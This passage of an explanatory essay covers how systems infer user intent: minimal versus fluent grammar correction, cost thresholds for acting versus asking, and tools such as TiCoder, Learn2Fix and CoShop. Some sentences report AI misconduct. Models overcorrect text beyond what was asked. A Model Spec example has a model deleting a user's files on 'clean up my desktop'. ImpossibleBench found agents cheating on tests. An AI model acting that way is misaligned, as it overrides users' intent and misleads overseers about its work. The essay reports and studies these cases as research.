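Correcting someone's prose raises the same problem, and researchers have long distinguished two goals. *Minimal-edit* correction fixes errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation and otherwise keeps the writer's words. *Fluency* correction may also replace words and restructure sentences so that the text sounds natural. For example, a minimal correction of "She go to market yesterday for buy a fish" is "She went to the market yesterday to buy a fish." A fluent rewrite might be "Yesterday she popped out to the market for some fish." That reads well, but it implies that the trip was quick, which the writer didn't say, and "some fish" may not mean one fish.

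Tests of minimal correction usually come from the writing of people learning English. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that they give precision more weight than recall, because a wrong change is considered worse than a missed error. The usual score is

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A system with 80% precision and 50% recall scores 0.71, while one with 50% precision and 80% recall scores 0.54. A fluent rewrite tends to score poorly even if every change is an improvement, because each change that isn't in the reference correction lowers precision.

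Language models rewrite fluently but tend to change more than the errors. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that models told only to correct the grammar also swap synonyms and rephrase clauses that were already correct. The paper suggests this happens partly because the instruction gives a goal without saying which edits are allowed. This matches what Zhu and colleagues found with code, where one added clause made a large difference.

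*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) instead compares several attempts at a correction and keeps the individual edits that enough of them share. It tests this in seven languages, including Czech, Korean and Hindi. The method makes sense if most attempts fix a real error in the same way while changes of style vary between attempts. It would work less well where a model inserts the same unneeded phrase every time.

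A model can score well for minimal correction even when the writer would have preferred a more heavily edited version. Someone applying for a job in a second language may be glad of more fluent prose, and the people in Baumler and colleagues' study were content with edited drafts that were still closer to an AI's style than to their own. A teacher marking an essay, however, would want the student's sentences left recognisable, and a programmer with one wrong comparison in their code has seldom asked for any other improvement. A model that rewrites text to sound natural when asked only to correct the grammar has misread the user's intent, even if the result reads well.

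## When should a system act on its guess, offer choices or ask?

A system that infers what a user meant is often unsure of its guess. It can act on its best guess, offer several to choose from, or ask a question. Acting is quickest when the guess is right, but fixing a wrong correction can take much longer than answering a question. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much trouble a mistake would cause.

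### Weighing an error against a question

Suppose a tool repairs the shopkeeper's formula without saying so. If the repair is wrong, the shopkeeper loses ten minutes finding and fixing the mistake. Answering a question about the formula would take one minute. If the tool's guess is right with probability *p*, the average cost in minutes of acting on it is

10 × (1 − p)

This is below one minute only when p is above 0.9, so the tool should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. At 80%, acting would cost two minutes on average, twice as much as asking. For other costs, the tool should act when

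p > 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

This is a simple case of a rule from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It then made an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

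LookOut chose between these by expected utility, the average value of an action weighted by the probability of each outcome. Let G be the goal the user may have, E the evidence and A the action. The expected utility of acting is

P(G | E) × u(A, G) + (1 − P(G | E)) × u(A, not G)

where u(A, G) is the value of acting when the user has the goal and u(A, not G) is its value when they don't. Asking and doing nothing have similar formulas, and the system picks whichever option scores highest.

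Doing nothing is a real option when nobody has asked for help. In the earlier example, a user rewrote one date in a report and left the others. An editor could offer to change the rest, with these costs in minutes:

| What the editor does | User wants the change | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the other dates silently | 0 | 10 |
| Asks | 1 | 1 |
| Does nothing | 4 | 0 |

If the user wants the change with probability p, the average loss is 10 × (1 − p) for making the change, 1 for asking and 4 × p for doing nothing. The editor should therefore do nothing when p is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 90%, and make the change when it is above 90%.

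These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users set the thresholds themselves.

LookOut could also do less when its guess was uncertain. If it couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. A correction tool could similarly fix the part with a clear correction and leave the doubtful part unchanged.

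The rule works only if the system's probabilities are accurate. A tool that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time will act when it should ask.

### Cheaper mistakes and short lists

An undo button saves time only if the user notices the error. Suppose undoing a wrong repair takes the shopkeeper half a minute, and an unnoticed error still wastes ten minutes. If the shopkeeper notices 80% of errors because the tool highlights its changes, the shopkeeper loses an average of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4 minutes per error.

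| How the tool makes the change | Average cost of an error | When to act without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Silently, with no undo | 10 minutes | Above 90% |
| With undo, but the user notices 10% of errors | 9.05 minutes | Above 89% |
| With undo and highlighting, and the user notices 80% | 2.4 minutes | Above 58% |
| With undo, and the user notices every error | 0.5 minutes | Always |

Undo alone has little effect on the threshold here, but making the change visible moves it a lot. In the last row, an error is less trouble for the user than a question, so asking is never worthwhile. Sketch-n-Sketch, an editor for programs that draw pictures, is close to this case because users immediately see the effect of each drag.

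Offering a short list can be better than either acting or asking. Suppose the tool's best guess has a 60% chance of being right, but its top three guesses include the right one 90% of the time. Reading the list takes half a minute, and if the right repair is missing, the user also spends a minute answering a question. The list therefore takes an average of 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6 minutes of the user's time, compared with one minute for asking and an average of four for acting silently.

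A list of choices has to be short, with options that are easy to tell apart. A list of every smallest repair can have thousands of entries and still leave out the intended one. Comparing even a few programs can take a long time if the user has to read the code, so some systems instead ask what the program should do.

### TiCoder

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, which has users approve or reject tests. *Intent Formalization* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the example of a request to find "the shared elements from two lists". The request doesn't specify whether an element repeated in both lists should appear once or several times in the result. TiCoder shows the user a test in which the result keeps the duplicates. If the user rejects it, TiCoder discards every program that keeps them.

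TiCoder first has a language model write a set of programs and a set of tests from the user's description. It runs every test on every program and gives each test the score

size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

where one group contains the programs that pass the test and the other those that fail it. A test that splits 100 programs 50–50 scores 1, because either answer will eliminate half of them. A 90–10 split scores 0.11. If all the programs pass, the score is 0, since approving the test would eliminate nothing. TiCoder asks about the highest-scoring test, discards the programs that conflict with the answer, and repeats the process if necessary.

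One question of this kind would settle the earlier case of `countUpper`, the Java function that counted certain letters. Two readings of the function passed the test that had been failing, but for "AeioOU" one returns 3 and the other returns 2, so the developer only has to say which number is right.

SpecFix, which rewrites ambiguous descriptions, also groups programs by their behaviour, but it relies on examples the user has already supplied. TiCoder can ask the user for a missing example.

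Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers, most of them from universities. Each did three small tasks, and each task came with five programs, only one of which was correct. In one condition, the programmers saw all five programs at once. In the others, they first answered questions about two tests, and the assistant removed the programs that conflicted with their answers.

| What participants did first | Chose correctly | Average time | Reported mental workload (0–100) |
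|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approved or rejected two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the output for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from approving or rejecting tests was statistically significant. The improvement from supplying outputs was not, nor were the differences in time.

People made more mistakes when they had to supply an output than when they judged a proposed one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a test that wrongly gave 3. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so the researchers recommend letting users skip a question.

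This was a favourable setting for TiCoder because the functions were short and the researchers had chosen tests that each caught one or two of the wrong programs.

They also ran a much larger simulation on two sets of short Python problems, in which a correct solution answered the questions. For GPT-4-32k on one of the sets, MBPP, the top-ranked program was correct 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one approve-or-reject question and 84% after five. Averaged over the seven models and both sets, the gain was about 15 percentage points after one question and 26 after five. When the simulated user also corrected wrong outputs, the gain after five questions was 33.5 points. (The paper's abstract gives 46 points, but its detailed scores don't support that figure.)

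Most of the benefit therefore comes early. In the shopkeeper's case, a first question that makes success 15 percentage points more likely takes one minute and saves 1.5 minutes on average. A second question also takes a minute but adds only about five points, which saves half a minute, so the system should stop after the first. If an error wasted an hour, the second question would be worth asking too.

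The simulated answers were always right, so real users would gain less. TiCoder also can't choose a correct program that the model never generated. GPT-4-32k generated at least one correct program for 87% of the MBPP problems, so TiCoder was already close to its limit after five questions.

Running the programs against the tests seems to matter, as well as having the tests. When Fakhoury and colleagues put all of a problem's available tests in the prompt, GPT-4-32k solved 81% of the MBPP problems and 70% of the HumanEval problems. After one TiCoder question, it solved 82% and 76%. A model can still write code that fails a test in its prompt, but TiCoder discards any program that fails an approved test.

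The user also keeps the approved tests and can run them again after later changes. In the original version, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 questions on MBPP and 1.5 on HumanEval to propose a test that matched the simulated user's intent.

### Learn2Fix

TiCoder asks questions while the code is being written. *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (Böhme, Geethal and Pham, 2019) describes Learn2Fix, which asks questions after a user finds a bug. The user needs only one input for which the program gives the wrong answer.

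The paper's example is another program that classifies triangles. The programmer wrote `a == b == c` to check whether all three sides are equal. In C, this compares a with b, which gives 1 if they are equal, and then compares that 1 with c. The program therefore calls a triangle with sides 2, 2, 2 isosceles. If this is the only test, a repair tool could replace the condition with `a == 2`, which passes but introduces a different bug.

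Learn2Fix makes small changes to the failing input, runs the program on the results, and asks the user whether each output shows the bug. For a triangle with sides 3, 3, 3, the program outputs "isosceles", which is wrong. For 3, 2, 2 it correctly outputs "isosceles". For 2, 2, 1 it outputs "equilateral", which is wrong and shows that the bug affects some isosceles triangles too.

Learn2Fix uses these answers to learn a logical condition that holds for every failing case and no passing one. It uses the condition to predict which new inputs will fail and asks mainly about those, because most inputs to a faulty program still produce correct output, so asking about random ones would reveal little about the bug. After 10, 20 or 30 questions, it gives the collected tests to GenProg, the repair tool that deletes and copies statements.

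Böhme and colleagues tried this on 552 faulty programs from programming contests, using the corrected version of each program to answer the questions. For the median program, the learned condition correctly labelled 75% of a separate set of tests after 10 questions and 84% after 30. The table shows how well GenProg's patches did on held-out tests.

| Tests given to GenProg | Average share of held-out tests still failing |
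|---|---|
| Tests written by people | 14.9% |
| From 10 questions | 13.8% |
| From 20 questions | 10.1% |
| From 30 questions | 10.3% |

GenProg repaired fewer programs with Learn2Fix's tests, so these averages cover different sets of programs. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out harder programs that GenProg failed to patch.

The repair step also needed more than yes-or-no answers. GenProg requires the correct output for every test, and Böhme and colleagues assumed that the user would supply it. Participants in the TiCoder study made more mistakes when they had to supply outputs. Learn2Fix also works only for programs that take and return numbers. Even 20 one-minute questions would be too many for a bug that wastes ten minutes of the user's time.

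A system can ask developers about a program's internal behavior. *Program Repair*, the 2022 survey by Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, suggests turning candidate patches into questions, such as what value a variable should have at a certain line or whether a statement should run during a given test. A developer may be able to answer these without working through each patch. JDIAL, the tool that let users correct a variable partway through a run, also relied on users knowing how the program should behave internally.

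### Predicting the next request

A system can also offer choices before the user says anything is wrong. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, tested whether language models can predict what change a user will request next. A chat window could show the predictions as suggestions, so the user could send one with a click instead of typing it.

Kikuta built a benchmark, EditRecBench, from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In each of its 12,298 examples, an AI model had produced something such as a program, document or email, and the user had then asked for a change. The models being tested saw the conversation before that request and made five predictions of what the user would ask for. The test set has 1,136 examples, all from 2025.

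Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, broke the user's real request into separate requirements. A prediction counted as a match only if it covered all of them. A person checked 100 examples and agreed with the model on 93.

| Source of the five predictions | First prediction matched | Any of the five matched | Request with no new information | Request with new information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28% | 47% | 57% | 18% |
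| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14% | 26% | 33% | 8% |
| Five common requests, the same every time | 6% | 17% | 20% | 9% |

The last two columns give the chance that at least one of the five matched, depending on whether the request contained something the model couldn't have inferred from the conversation. For example, after a model polished an email asking for a training session, the user asked it to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting, which nobody had mentioned. Even a better model would have trouble predicting that. Judging by the scores, about a quarter of the requests contained new information like this.

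Detailed requests were also hard to predict. GPT-6.1 Sol matched 66% of requests with one requirement but only 13% of those with three or more.

The best model's first prediction is right 28% of the time, far below the 90% needed to justify risking a ten-minute mistake. Suggestions can be useful at much lower accuracy, because nothing changes until the user picks one. But reading them still takes time, so Kikuta trained a small model to estimate the chance that at least one of the five suggestions was right and to hide the list if that chance was too low.

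At one setting, this filter showed GPT-6.1 Sol's suggestions in 28% of cases. Of the lists shown, 62% contained a match, compared with 47% of all lists, but users would have seen only 37% of the matches the model had found. Across the eight models tested, this setting raised the share of lists containing a match by 12 to 25 percentage points.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how long the suggestions take to read. Suppose a match saves the user 20 seconds of typing:

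| Time to read the list | Average saving, always shown | Average saving, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 seconds | −0.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The filter hides too many useful suggestions if users read quickly, while showing the list every time wastes more time than it saves if they read more slowly. Kikuta didn't test the suggestions on users, so the time they would take in practice is unknown. Every example in the benchmark also comes from a point where the user went on to request a change. In ordinary use, many responses need no change, and any suggestion after them would be a distraction.

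### Users who don't know what they want yet

All of these methods assume that the user has an answer to give, but *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that users often don't. For example, asking someone buying their first hiking boots what lug depth they prefer won't help if they have never heard of it. Lug depth is the depth of the tread, and it affects what ground they can safely walk on.

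Saracay and colleagues divide the features of a product by what a person needs before they can form a preference:

- *Search features*, such as price, need only a question.
- *Experience features* need examples, because people know what they like when they see it.
- *Credence features*, such as the choice between two unfamiliar fabrics, need an explanation.

One study asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and answer questions about ten features. They could ask for examples or an explanation when unsure, and everyone did at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The same feature could be obvious to one person and need explaining to another. The study didn't test whether the preferences lasted or whether people would have been happy with a sweater that met them.

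The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an AI model talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The shopper's target is something a real person bought or rated highly, but the shopper initially knows only a few of the features that matter. The model succeeds if its list contains the target and the shopper picks it.

None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time on any of the three product types (clothes, films and books). Finding the item was evidently much easier than helping the shopper work out what to look for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference, but 27.7% when some preferences emerged only through examples or explanations.

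The models typically asked six to ten questions per conversation but didn't explain technical features unprompted. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the shopper to confirm something they had already made clear. When the models showed examples, they often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. Replacing these descriptions with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36% to 46%. The researchers also gave two models the shopper's past ratings, which might reveal lasting preferences, but this didn't help either model.

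CoShop's simulated shoppers are simpler than real people. Each starts with a fixed target and never changes their mind, so their preferences already exist, even if they haven't stated them. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark with simulated users, includes preferences that form only when the user comes across an option they wouldn't have thought of.

The same difficulty probably affects corrections. A user who can't say how formal an email should be may be able to choose between two versions of its opening line. TiCoder's tests seem to have helped in this way. Several participants were confused by a task that asked for the largest product of an "increasing contiguous subsequence". Those without tests struggled to say what confused them until they had made up an example, while those with tests could point to a test. A concrete result can help users decide what they want, as well as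 help the system find out.

A clarifying question can therefore take a minute and still produce no usable answer. Acting immediately on a guess that is 80% likely to be right loses two minutes on average. If the shopkeeper has only a 50% chance of being able to answer, asking first loses the same amount, 1 + 0.5 × 2 minutes, because the tool must still guess half the time. If the chance of an answer is lower than that, the tool would do better to act, or to show both totals for a sample order and let the shopkeeper choose.

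### Developers' published guidelines

AI developers also publish guidelines on how their models should interpret requests. OpenAI includes its guidelines in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the October 2026 version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, where it wrote that models should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and use judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to what people intend.

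Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what someone wants. In Bayesian terms, that evidence helps set the prior.

An earlier version of OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a model that deletes all of a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop". The model should consider which of its actions would be wrong if it had misread the request, and ask first when necessary. The decision rule also supports asking here. If losing the files would set the user back ten hours and a question takes one minute, the model should ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure that the user wants them deleted. Moving the files into a folder would be easy to reverse, so the model could do that with much less confidence.

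A model that works alone for a long time can't ask about everything. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes models that fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Under this approach, a coding agent can choose a variable name itself but has reason to be careful before changing a live database.

Mistakes in the request itself need a different response, because following the instruction exactly may defeat its purpose. OpenAI clarified in August how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A wrong test is one such premise for a coding agent. ImpossibleBench found that some agents cheated much less often when they were allowed to stop and report a conflict between the tests and the description.

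General guidance is hardest to apply when the evidence is balanced. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) mainly adds the criticism that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. A request to delete every file is easy to classify as risky, but it is harder to decide whether to change the other dates in a report, because the drawbacks of each choice vary between users.

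Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its model, Claude. Askell and colleagues write that it "plays a crucial role in our training process" and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. OpenAI presents the new Model Spec more as a target. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully meet the updated guidelines and said it was exploring new ways to train them to do so.
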